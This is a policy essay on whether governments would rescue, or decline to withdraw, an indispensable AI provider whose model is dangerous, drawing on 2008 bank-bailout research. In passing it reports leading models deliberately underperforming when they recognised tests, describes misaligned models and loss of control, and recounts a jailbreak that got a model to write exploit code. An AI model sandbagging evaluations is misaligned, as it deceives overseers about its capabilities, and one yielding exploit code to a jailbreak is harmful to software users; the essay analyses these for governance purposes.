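# Where the bank bailout comparison breaks down for dangerous AI providers

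## What a bank rescue does and how the comparison reached AI companies

In a bank rescue, or bailout, a government uses public money, guarantees or loans to keep a failing bank in business. The best-known examples are from the 2008 financial crisis, when the United States, Britain and other countries bought shares in some of their largest banks because they expected the collapse of one to bring down others and cut off credit to everyone else. People call a firm in that position "too big to fail". In recent years economists, journalists and politicians have applied the phrase to AI providers, meaning companies such as OpenAI that develop an AI model and serve it to customers. Some expect governments to protect these companies as they protected the banks.

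The bank bailout comparison works reasonably well for an AI provider that runs out of money. It works less well for a provider whose model turns out to be dangerous while much of the economy depends on it, because the money that can make a bank solvent does not make a model safe. How much this difference matters depends on what a rescue repairs, which the example of a single bank can show.

### What the money repairs

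Suppose a bank has assets worth 100, mostly loans to households and firms, and owes its depositors 92. The remaining 8 is its equity, which belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses before the depositors do. Then some borrowers default and the loans lose 10 in value. The bank's assets are now worth 90 but it still owes 92, so it is insolvent. Now suppose the government gives the bank 10 in cash in return for new shares.

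| | Assets | Deposits | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loss | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| After a loss of 10 | 90 | 92 | −2 |
| After an injection of 10 | 100 | 92 | 8 |

The bank can pay again the same day, because it was short of money and the government has supplied it. But the loss remains. Even if the government takes every share, it has paid 10 for equity worth 8, so taxpayers lose the 2 that depositors would otherwise have lost. The prospect of a rescue also creates moral hazard, which means taking more risk because one expects someone else to bear the loss, and there is evidence that rescued banks stay risky.

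A bank can also be illiquid, meaning that it cannot pay what is due now even though its assets exceed its debts. Suppose the healthy bank's assets of 100 consist of 10 in cash and 90 in loans that fall due over several years. If depositors ask for 30 tomorrow, the bank cannot pay them. A central bank can lend it the missing 20 and take the loans as security. Without that help, the bank must sell loans quickly. If buyers offer 70 cents on the dollar, it must sell loans worth about 28.6 to raise 20. It loses about 8.6 on the sale, which is more than its equity, so it becomes insolvent.

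A run occurs when many creditors withdraw at once because each expects the others to. This is sensible for each of them, since those who withdraw late may get nothing. A run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 started a wider panic, and US regulators closed that bank, Signature Bank and First Republic that spring. *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (Tarullo, 2026) ranks the three among the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets. Contagion is the spread of one firm's failure to others through debts, shared holdings or fear. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces a standard definition of systemic risk to research on the 1930s, when local bank failures set off cascades across the financial system.

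Besides rescuing a failing bank or letting it collapse, authorities can use a procedure called resolution. An authority takes over the bank under special legal powers, keeps its vital services going and winds up or sells the rest. After 2008 the US Congress gave the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, the power to take over very large institutions in this way. Large banks also had to prepare "living wills", plans for their own orderly bankruptcy. Zhang (2026) points out that hardly anyone used either the new power or the living wills in the panic of March 2023.

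### The provider and its model

A misaligned model is an AI model that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The misalignment may well go unnoticed. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites experiments in which leading models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that most writing about "loss of control" over AI concerns a takeover by very capable misaligned systems, but argue that people can lose control of things they care about to far less capable systems. Models can also be dangerous for other reasons, such as being useful to criminals. Misalignment is the hardest case for the bank comparison because the problem is the model's own aims.

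The model is also distinct from the company. A provider can withdraw a model, taking it out of service for some or all users, and stay in business. A model can also keep running under a new owner after its provider goes bankrupt. The harm from a withdrawal depends on the fallback, which is the older model, rival's model or human process that takes over. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want the law to cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. That may be a good way to write safety rules, because a company, unlike a model, can answer for its conduct, but paying the company does not change the model.

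So a provider's finances may be sound or failing, and its model may be safe or dangerous, in any combination.

| | Model safe | Model dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Finances sound** | Nobody needs rescuing | The provider can pay its bills; the issue is whether the model stays in service |
| **Finances failing** | An ordinary bailout case, close to the bank of 2008 | Public money would keep the company going, and perhaps the dangerous model with it |

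The main arguments about AI rescues concern different cells. People who expect politics to protect AI providers take their evidence from the lower left, where a useful company has run out of money, and apply it to the right-hand column. People who think a dangerous model can simply be replaced mostly have the upper right in mind, where the company has funds and can serve something else. There are two opposed views about the lower right. One is that a rescue prolongs the danger. The other is that a rescue offers the chance of a takeover and pause, in which the state gains control of the provider and uses that control to halt the dangerous model or its further development.

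### Two things people mean by "rescue"

The table also shows that "saving" a firm, in everyday talk, can mean two different things. A financial rescue gives the firm money, a guarantee or a loan. Forbearance is an authority's choice not to enforce a rule or close the firm, so that it carries on as before. With banks, the two often go together.

Suppose that the regulator of the insolvent bank above puts in no money and merely declines to close it, which is called forbearance. Equity stays at minus 2, and whether the delay helps depends on what happens next. If the remaining loans earn the bank 2 more than its costs over the next year, equity returns to zero and the regulator's decision seems justified. If another loan goes bad, equity falls further and the depositors stand to lose more.

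An AI provider can receive either public money or forbearance without the other. A company with billions in the bank may need no public money but still benefit from forbearance, if a regulator knows that its model is misaligned and leaves it in service because hospitals, software firms and government offices rely on it. The danger then remains. A government could also lend a failing provider money on condition that it withdraw the model, which would be a conventional bailout that ends the danger. Anyone who predicts that governments "will bail out AI" should therefore say whether they mean funding or forbearance. The worry about dangerous models is largely about forbearance and rescue bias, the tendency of governments in a crisis to keep an indispensable institution running when stopping it would be better.

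### Borrowing the rules for banks

Researchers first borrowed banking's rules for preventing a crisis. Vipra and Korinek (2023) make an early version of the comparison in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. They expect the market for the most capable models to tend towards monopoly, because a leading model costs a great deal to train and little to serve. Much of an industry may then come to run on one model, and an error in that model could bring the industry to a halt. They add that a provider can cut off access at any time, which could be catastrophic for businesses built on the model.

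Their remedy comes from the treatment of systemically important banks, which face closer scrutiny and must hold capital in proportion to their risks. Regulators could likewise require the developers of leading models to invest proportionally in safety research. But safety research doesn't protect against losses in the way capital does. The bank's equity of 8 absorbs the first 8 of any loss, whatever caused it. Safety research may make an accident less likely, but money already spent on it can't cover the damage if a misaligned model does harm.

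Mehta has since taken the borrowing much further, with AI counterparts for six mechanisms from Basel III, the international bank rules written after 2008. A tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" would face the strictest standards. Living wills would become plans for interrupting or retiring dangerous models, which would bring hidden dependencies to light before a crisis. In place of a bank's risk-weighted assets there is a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do:

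ECAR = C × A × R

Here ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy and R is its reach into other systems. A and R run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the sector. A model with C of 100, A of 0.5 and R of 0.2 scores 10. If the same model is connected to many more customers and R rises to 0.8, it scores 40. The higher the score, the more testing, auditing and restriction the developer faces. Mehta designed the scheme for models that companies use internally before release, and proposes extending it to released products later.

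Mehta acknowledges that the analogy fails in places. In the bank example, anyone with the books could check that equity equaled assets minus deposits, but there is no such accounting identity for auditing a model's safety. AI also has no lender of last resort. A central bank can still supply the system with money when a bank's buffers fail, whereas nothing comparable exists for a misaligned system that has begun to spread.

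Other writers apply bank supervision to AI companies without borrowing capital ratios. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes bank supervision as wide powers to gather information, combined with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview staff at every level and require changes when they see something worrying. In the AI version, the law would require companies to submit to supervision before training models above some threshold of computing power. Supervisors could delay a deployment, order modifications or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Because these powers cover the model as well as the company, they are closer to the problem of dangerous AI providers than any capital rule.

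The staffing seems feasible. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that in 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight most important bank holding companies, and counts only three to six American companies at the frontier of AI. It acknowledges that AI lacks the widely agreed measures of risk that finance has. It also warns of capture, in which supervisors come to share the interests of the firms they watch and enforce the rules too leniently, a danger Wills also lists. Capture matters here because lenient enforcement against an indispensable provider is effectively forbearance.

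Financial regulators have also approached AI providers as suppliers that banks depend on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) predicted that Britain would designate the major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would bring them partly under financial regulation. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reported that, as of October, no regime yet treated the provider of a model shared by many financial firms' AI agents as a critical third party.

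### The "backstop" and the argument about money

The comparison had entered public debate by 2024, when a West Hawaii Today opinion piece, *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario*, called OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia too big to fail. It became a political dispute on 5 November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference in California that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chip purchases. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*, Friar spoke of "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", and explained that it would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more against a given amount of equity. When asked whether this meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly."

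A guarantee of this kind is a rescue agreed in advance, in which the government repays the debt if the borrower cannot. Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had "muddied the point". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*: "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". Within two days, Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that officials said the idea was not being considered.

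The retraction did not settle much, because the argument that OpenAI is too big to fail never depended on what its executives wanted. Axios quotes Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security advisor, on how trouble at OpenAI could spread. If OpenAI stumbled, other companies would feel less pressure to buy chips. Those chips are collateral for billions of dollars of loans, so a fall in demand would reduce the collateral's value and lenders would lose money. This is contagion in the banking sense, although Singh doubted that the government would step in. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, suspects that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout, because the impression reassures investors and makes politicians slow to end their support.

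Nearly everyone in this argument is thinking of a company that has run out of money. On 18 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the White House to ask about loan guarantees, tax credits and subsidies. In the letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she accused OpenAI of taking on debt, making risky bets and then demanding a bailout, behaviour she said Americans had seen before. A year later, Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged Democrats to rule out public funds for the industry's "financial precarity" under any circumstance. People have since used the word "bailout" more broadly. When President Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as head of Nvidia, Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) reported the episode as the AI industry's first government bailout, though Nvidia's trouble concerned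 its chief executive and not its debts.

None of these disputes is about whether a model is safe, and the proposed remedies don't address that question either. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would create a public fund holding half the shares of large AI companies. Its "No bailout" clause would forbid the fund to spend money on an insolvent AI company or on preventing a company's failure. The clause would not cover a profitable provider that kept a misaligned model in service because regulators were unwilling to switch it off.

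## The case that politics will protect AI providers as it protected banks

People who expect governments to protect AI providers are usually predicting what politicians will do, and many of them would be sorry to see it happen. They think that when a provider on which much of the economy relies gets into trouble, officials will face heavy pressure not to let it fail or switch off its model. Similar pressure in 2008 helped persuade the US House of Representatives to approve a bank rescue four days after rejecting one. On this view, the pressure would be much the same whether the provider had run out of money or had a misaligned model in service, since shareholders, lenders and customers stand to lose either way.

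### Small groups with a lot to lose

Part of the political pressure to protect a provider comes from companies that would lose money if its model were withdrawn. Suppose that a misaligned model has a 1% chance of doing $2 trillion of damage if it stays in service for another year. The expected damage is $20 billion, or about $59 for each of 340 million Americans. Suppose also that withdrawing the model would cost 50 companies $200 million each, or $10 billion in total. Withdrawal would leave the country better off, but each company would have a strong reason to lobby against it, while hardly anyone would campaign over an expected loss of $59 from damage that may never happen.

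The bank rescue of 2008 also spread its cost over all taxpayers and gave its most direct benefits to one industry. The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act allowed the Treasury to spend up to $700 billion on banks' bad assets and, as it turned out, on their shares. *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2009) compares each House member's vote on the act with the donations the member received from the finance, insurance and property industries in an average election cycle. It controls for ideology, inferred from the member's earlier votes. A rise of one standard deviation in donations (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a 6-percentage-point rise in the chance of voting for the rescue. The link survived added controls for party, state and the share of constituents who worked in finance.

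To test whether donors simply give to politicians who already agree with them, Mian and colleagues looked at 24 members who voted knowing that they would not run again. If donors did, donations should have predicted these members' votes too, but they did not. This suggests that the hope of future donations moved votes, though 24 people is a small group and the researchers are cautious about cause and effect.

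Congress authorized the rescue, but regulators and the Treasury decided which banks got the money. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, examined the largest scheme, which put $205 billion into 707 institutions. Company filings showed that 424 of the 529 listed firms in their sample had applied, and regulators approved 337. Firms with political connections were no more likely to apply, but their applications were more likely to succeed, even after allowing for size and financial health.

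| Political connection | Rise in the chance of approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A director who had worked at a banking regulator or the Treasury | 9.1 |
| Headquarters in the district of a House member on a key finance committee | 6.3 |
| One standard deviation more lobbying, relative to the firm's size | 7.6 |
| One standard deviation more campaign donations, relative to the firm's size | 5.0 |

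They then tested connections that should not have helped a bank, such as donations to candidates who lost or lobbying of agencies with no part in the scheme. These had little effect, which makes it less likely that connected banks were simply more suitable for aid in some way the data missed. *Corporate Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* finds that politically active firms also received more money and got it sooner.

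Duchin and Sosyura excluded the eight largest recipients, including Citigroup and JP Morgan, from their sample because the government would arguably have funded those banks whatever their connections. Their study therefore shows the effect of lobbying among banks that the country could probably have done without. The exclusion may be the most relevant detail for AI, since a leading AI provider would be more like one of the eight. The government protected those banks mainly because it feared what their collapse would do.

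### Fear of losses that nobody can trace

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to absorb $30 billion of losses so that JPMorgan Chase would buy the investment bank Bear Stearns. The deal was unpopular. According to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the lawyer Matthew Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against monopolies, the backlash was central to the decision to let Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in September. The crisis then got much worse, and the government took over the insurer AIG the next day. Officials might conclude that refusing a bailout can cost more than granting one, because they let Lehman fail on principle and spent a far larger sum within 48 hours.

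Something similar happened in Congress. Share prices fell steeply when the House rejected the rescue on 29 September, and on 3 October 58 members switched their votes from no to yes, while only one switched from yes to no. The fall in share prices was not the only reason, since the second bill also raised the limit on deposit insurance and added tax breaks. But Mian and colleagues found that members were more likely to switch if their districts had more mortgage defaults and more people working in finance, which fits the idea that they were responding to voters with something to lose.

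David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the AI version of this argument in November 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI's "backstop" remark. In a post that the Open Markets Institute quotes, he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth, and added, "A reversal would risk recession. We can't afford to go backwards." Scherer replies that later data show AI adding little, if anything, to GDP in 2025. Scherer may be right, but an official who believes Sacks's claim will act on it, and nobody will have time to settle the question during a crisis.

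Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported on 26 November that the Bank of England expected large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bank of England: Surge in AI Borrowing Adds to Financial System Risks* (2026) reported that the Bank also found the financing increasingly complex, circular and opaque, which made stress in one area more likely to spread to another. This opacity matters politically because officials who cannot find out who holds a firm's debts cannot tell how bad its failure would be, and the cautious choice is to prevent it.

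This fear also applies to withdrawing a dangerous model. Suppose a solvent provider earns most of its revenue from one model and has borrowed against that revenue. An order to withdraw the model would threaten the loans as surely as a collapse in demand would. Officials would also have to guess which hospitals, payrolls and government offices depended on it. They would therefore face two sets of losses they could not trace, compared with one in 2008.

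### Who tells the officials what is going on

Duchin and Sosyura found that politically connected banks turned out to be worse investments after the 2008 rescue. The best-connected quarter of recipients fell behind the least-connected quarter by 0.2 percentage points in quarterly return on assets and 1.4 points in quarterly stock returns, though the two groups had performed about equally well before the rescue. Duchin and Sosyura noted that the connected banks should have been the better investments if they had won support by giving the Treasury accurate news of their own prospects. That could have been a respectable reason for listening to them, since officials need information quickly in a crisis and the firm in trouble usually has the most.

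Bank regulators could check what banks told them. They examined banks on site and rated each one from 1 to 5 on six factors, including its capital and the quality of its loans. The provider of a misaligned model built the model, holds the records of its behaviour and employs many of the people who could interpret them. An official who wants to know how dangerous the model is, or how long customers would need to switch, will have to start by asking the provider, which has the most to lose from the answer.

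### Savings, contracts and China

Politicians also notice when voters lose money. In July 2008, before the bank rescue, Congress passed a bill to help homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages. Mian and colleagues found that a Republican's chance of supporting it rose by 12.6 percentage points with each standard deviation increase in the district's mortgage default rate. Defaults on credit cards and car loans, which the bill did not address, had no such effect. The response to mortgage defaults was about twice as strong in competitive districts.

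With AI, the exposed voters are those with savings in shares. In March 2026 the eight largest American technology companies made up 36% of the S&P 500, the main index of US shares, by the Open Markets Institute's count. The top eight made up 15% at the height of the dot-com boom. Roughly 60% of Americans own some stock, a record high. Most of them own little, since the richest tenth of families hold about 85% of stock wealth, but many people look at their own retirement accounts rather than at how stock wealth is distributed nationally.

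Leicht gives three reasons why OpenAI seems too big to fail. The first is the stock market, because a crash, he writes, is "political poison for any incumbent". The second is the company's contracts with chipmakers, data centre builders, large corporations and foreign governments, which all have a reason to argue for its survival. *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (January 2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, put the company's commitments at nearly $1.4 trillion over eight years, through "often circular" partnerships with companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave.

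The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank shows how quickly a company's partners can sway the government. US regulators seized the bank on Friday 10 March 2023. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 that federal insurance covers, and many belonged to technology investors and founders, who warned officials that the whole tech sector and many smaller banks were at risk. By Sunday evening regulators had guaranteed every deposit. The Open Markets Institute calls this a covert bailout of about $20 billion and says there was no real risk of contagion. That is hard to reconcile with its own account, in which the bank's collapse set off the run on First Republic. But even if the clients were wrong, they only had to be loud and plausible for two days. The customers of a leading AI provider could do the same if a regulator proposed to withdraw the model they had built their businesses on.

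Leicht's third pillar is AI's growing value as a utility, both to the economy and to the state in its rivalry with China. A better precedent here than the bank rescues of 2008, which offer no close parallel, is the 1971 rescue of Lockheed, which the US government undertook because it did not want to lose its largest defence contractor. Sacks himself pointed out that needing AI is not the same as needing OpenAI, but Leicht finds it hard to see how OpenAI could collapse while the rest of the industry survived. On national security, Scherer answers that if some military uses of AI are valuable, the government can fund research on them without saving the companies. That is a reason to refuse the companies money, but it doesn't address an official's fear that switching off the best American model for three months will hand China the lead.

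### Nvidia in November 2026

Most of these pressures came together at Nvidia, whose chips train and run most of the leading models. Chief executive Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 over extramarital affairs, one of them with a businesswoman whom US officials suspected of having worked for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied this. Nvidia's shares fell sharply and pulled the market down. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting and Chastised Them* that the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year by the end of the following week. The board had said days earlier that it was not considering Huang's return.

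Administration officials spent that weekend strategising, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026). President Trump dialled into the board's meeting. The vice-president and the secretaries of commerce and the Treasury also lobbied the directors, although the Treasury secretary had called for a "dramatic shake-up" at the company the week before. On Sunday evening the board voted unanimously to bring Huang back. On Monday Nvidia's shares rose by more than 34% and the S&P 500 by 4.7%.

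Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, give reasons that resemble the forces above. Trump was worried about the stock market and about a Chinese firm hiring Huang. Some economists feared that a longer slide in share prices would slow growth. Huang had been a trusted White House adviser on AI and had donated to the president's new ballroom, and Trump considered him irreplaceable because of "the vast amount of knowledge in his brain". At the end of 2025, Trump also held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia stock. The White House says outside institutions manage the accounts holding it without his involvement.

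The government spent no money on any of this, but it applied pressure and gave an assurance. The board wanted to know whether Huang was a national security risk, and Trump said afterwards that the administration had given the assurance based on everything it knew. The assurance may well have been correct, and Nvidia says its own investigation is continuing. Still, the officials who judged the risk also wanted the share price back up. Forbearance towards a dangerous model could work in much the same way, with someone in authority only having to say that the risk was acceptable and no public money being spent.

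A single episode supports only a limited conclusion. Nvidia makes chips and does not serve a leading model to the public, the trouble concerned a person rather than a product, and this president pays unusual attention to the stock market. Members of both parties in Congress objected at once. Still, the episode is recent evidence that a government can reverse a large company's decision within two weeks when the markets fall sharply enough, without calling the result a bailout.

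### Why each model becomes hard to remove

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), extends the argument from companies to the AI models themselves. MIRI is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that far outstrips humans in every intellectual capacity. Pieces in the series give their authors' views, not the institute's. The essay argues that an AI system would not have to seize control of the economy, because people will hand it over willingly and then find that they cannot take it back.

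On this argument, businesses give the most work to the best model they can afford, so the most capable model is also the most widely connected. If some future model is capable enough to threaten everyone, it will probably be running much of the economy already. Competition then leads businesses to drop their safeguards. The essay gives the example of two investment firms with equally good trading models, one of which employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, while the other just does what the model recommends. Once such models reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes many more trades and much more money, and the careful firm has to copy it or shrink.

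Once people rely on an AI, switching it off harms them. Suppose a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 patients a week to saving 200. If it later removes the AI, people will say it is letting 100 patients die every week, even though it has only returned to last year's standard of care. Each new model raises that standard again, so the harm from removing the current one keeps growing. Meanwhile, the evidence of danger stays ambiguous, and respectable experts can always argue that one more step is safe.

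The essay gives a small historical example. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting electric power nationwide for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, and Americans instead dimmed their lights voluntarily for one minute. The plan failed even though nobody had to be convinced of a threat. About 700 people died when the Texas grid failed in 2021. A government would have a very hard time imposing a comparable power cut to avert a danger that half the public did not believe in.

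Even an indispensable bank never had quite this hold. Depositors needed their money and borrowers needed credit, but no bank doubled its customers' survival rate, as the AI does for patients in MIRI's hospital example. That hospital, however, must choose between its AI and no AI. If an older model or a rival's could save 190 patients a week, withdrawing the current one would mean 10 more deaths a week rather than 100, which is a different political problem. The essay itself notes that AI is making it cheaper to switch software. It makes a strong case that societies will not give up AI in general, but it is less clear whether they would give up one provider's model, since that depends on whether a rival can fill the gap.

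### The forces on the other side

AI companies' unpopularity works against any rescue. Leicht thinks it could make a bailout a liability for the White House that delivered it, and names Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis as Republicans already positioning themselves against AI. On the left, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, argue that the Obama administration never shook the perception that it had rescued the bankers and left everyone else without help. They want Democrats to learn from that and refuse to bail out AI companies.

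The industry also employs few voters. Leicht argues that governments rescue firms for their political relevance, not their market value, and that the 2009 rescue of the American carmakers was about jobs in Michigan. General Motors had 242,000 employees in 2008. OpenAI has about 4,000, by the Open Markets Institute's count, and most of them live in California, which is seldom competitive in presidential elections.

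Leicht has two further reasons to be sceptical that a bailout was ever likely. He argues that a crash would not destroy much of real value, because other companies could take over the data centres, chips and engineers. It would also weaken the case for a rescue, since people would ask why such an important technology could not cover its costs.

His doubts are persuasive about a provider that has run out of money, but less so about one whose model is dangerous. Bankruptcy gives people a reason to think an AI company's product was overrated, while a model that alarms regulators gives them, if anything, a reason to think the opposite, and its customers may be using it more than ever. Reusing the chips would also not help a hospital that had built its procedures around that model. Any count of the jobs affected should include everyone whose work would stop on the day of the withdrawal, not just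 OpenAI's 4,000 employees.

Public dislike of AI companies might not sustain support for switching off a dangerous model. Voters who dislike the companies would presumably welcome the decision, which is a real difference from 2008, when few people wanted their own bank closed. But people can dislike an industry and still depend on what it sells, and some users grow attached to the model itself. Opposing a bailout also requires voters to give up nothing, whereas support for withdrawing a model might fade within a week if the withdrawal led to cancelled appointments.

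### What a promise to refuse money leaves open

Several politicians and campaign groups, including the Revolving Door Project, have tried to rule out a bailout in advance. Leicht thinks the White House's quick rejection of a backstop made a later bailout harder. In January 2026, having received no reply to her letter to the administration, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Sam Altman to ask when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout. However, her office says she still regards tax credits and loan guarantees as important tools for supporting critical industries. After Huang's return, Common Dreams quoted Senator Bernie Sanders as saying that if AI companies fail, "Big Tech oligarchs must bail them out, not taxpayers".

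Such promises are hard to keep. After 2008, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act with the stated aim of ending "too big to fail" and protecting taxpayers from bailouts, but in 2023 regulators guaranteed all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits. Mian and colleagues conclude that ideology can act as a partial commitment against rescues, although it did not stop the bank rescue from passing. They found that the link between donations and votes for that rescue was strong among more liberal members of Congress (12 percentage points for each standard deviation in donations) and close to zero among the more conservative, who objected to government intervention on principle.

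Even a government that keeps its promise not to bail out AI companies may leave a dangerous product in use. An insolvent company fails unless someone pays to save it, so the government can keep its promise by doing nothing. The Open Markets Institute's advice for AI companies on the verge of bankruptcy is to "do nothing". But if a provider is solvent and its model is misaligned, doing nothing keeps the promise and also leaves the model in service. People who want to protect the provider can then succeed by delaying a decision, without having to win a vote in Congress.

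A broader promise against bailouts might do better. Scherer borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Cheryl Block between overt bailouts, such as share purchases and loan guarantees, and covert ones, which include relief from taxes or other legal obligations. He opposes both kinds. On that definition, a regulator who excused an indispensable provider from a safety rule would be giving it a bailout, and the promise would forbid this. But if no law requires a provider to withdraw a model that turns out to be misaligned, leaving the model in service would not excuse the provider from any legal obligation, so the promise would not forbid it.

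Strictly refusing to give AI providers financial support could even make it harder to withdraw a dangerous model. If a provider earns nearly all its revenue from one model and owes lenders a great deal, a regulator who orders that model out of service may bankrupt the company. A government that has ruled out loans and guarantees will have one less way to limit the damage. Officials would then have to weigh an uncertain danger from the model against a default that they would cause and had promised not to cushion, and some would find reasons to wait for more evidence.

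## The case that a dangerous AI model can be withdrawn and replaced

Some people think customers could simply move to another model if a dangerous one were withdrawn, which would give officials less reason to wait for more evidence. They argue that an AI provider is unlike a bank because it has rivals with similar products and a government can remove the provider's model without closing the company. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In June the US government forced a leading model out of service within hours, and customers still had other models to use. But the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace a model that its staff had built their work around.

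### "They're not banks"

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who helped design the Obama administration's response to the 2008 crisis, made the argument in December 2025. Asked whether OpenAI could ever merit a government rescue, he answered "Definitely not", and said of AI companies that might go bankrupt, "they're not banks. They're not too big to fail." Furman advises OpenAI part-time on labour issues, as Harikrishnan (2025) notes in *OpenAI’s Spending Surge Rekindles Fears of an AI Bubble*. It is hard to tell which way that would bias him, since OpenAI had said it did not want a backstop but may gain, as Leicht suspects, from seeming too big to fail.

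Furman argues that trouble at an AI company would not spread as it did in 2008. Banks, money market funds and insurers then all held mortgage-backed securities they believed were safe, so falling house prices hurt them all at once. He expects a crash in AI shares to resemble the end of the dot-com boom, which led to a shallow recession, rather than cause anything like a bank run. Such a crash would still hurt the economy. Gizmodo's *The Most Worrying Bits from Bloomberg’s Worrisome AI Bubble Q&A* reports that in the same interview he described the American economy as "firing on one cylinder", with AI spending supplying much of the demand.

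The economist Gary Smith, quoted in Mind Matters, makes a similar case from leverage, the ratio of a firm's assets to its equity. Smith puts the leverage of investment banks in 2008 at 30 to 40. At 40, a 2.5% fall in the value of a bank's assets wipes out its equity. Most large technology firms have little or no leverage, so those to which OpenAI owes money could absorb the loss if it defaulted. Smith's argument dates from November 2025 and is weaker now because of the surge in AI borrowing that the Bank of England warned about a year later.

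The day after OpenAI's "backstop" remark, David Sacks of the White House wrote that the United States had at least five major companies developing leading models, and that "If one fails, others will take its place". Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, quotes the post and agrees with its conclusion, arguing that failure is normal in Silicon Valley and has the benefit of spreading talented people to other firms. Sacks later warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession, which is compatible with his post because the warning was about the whole industry, not one company.

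All four were discussing a company that runs out of money. Furman's and Smith's arguments do not apply well to a dangerous model, because withdrawing one harms customers mainly by stopping their work, which can hurt even a customer with no debts. Sacks's argument applies better. If five companies sell comparable models and one model has to be withdrawn, its users can turn to the other four companies. A withdrawal might even be easier for customers to handle than a bankruptcy, because the provider stays in business and can offer them an older model and help them switch.

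### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners who used it to defend software.

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

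Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic kept them running. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter at 5:21 p.m. imposing export controls.

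The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which is less capable than Fable.

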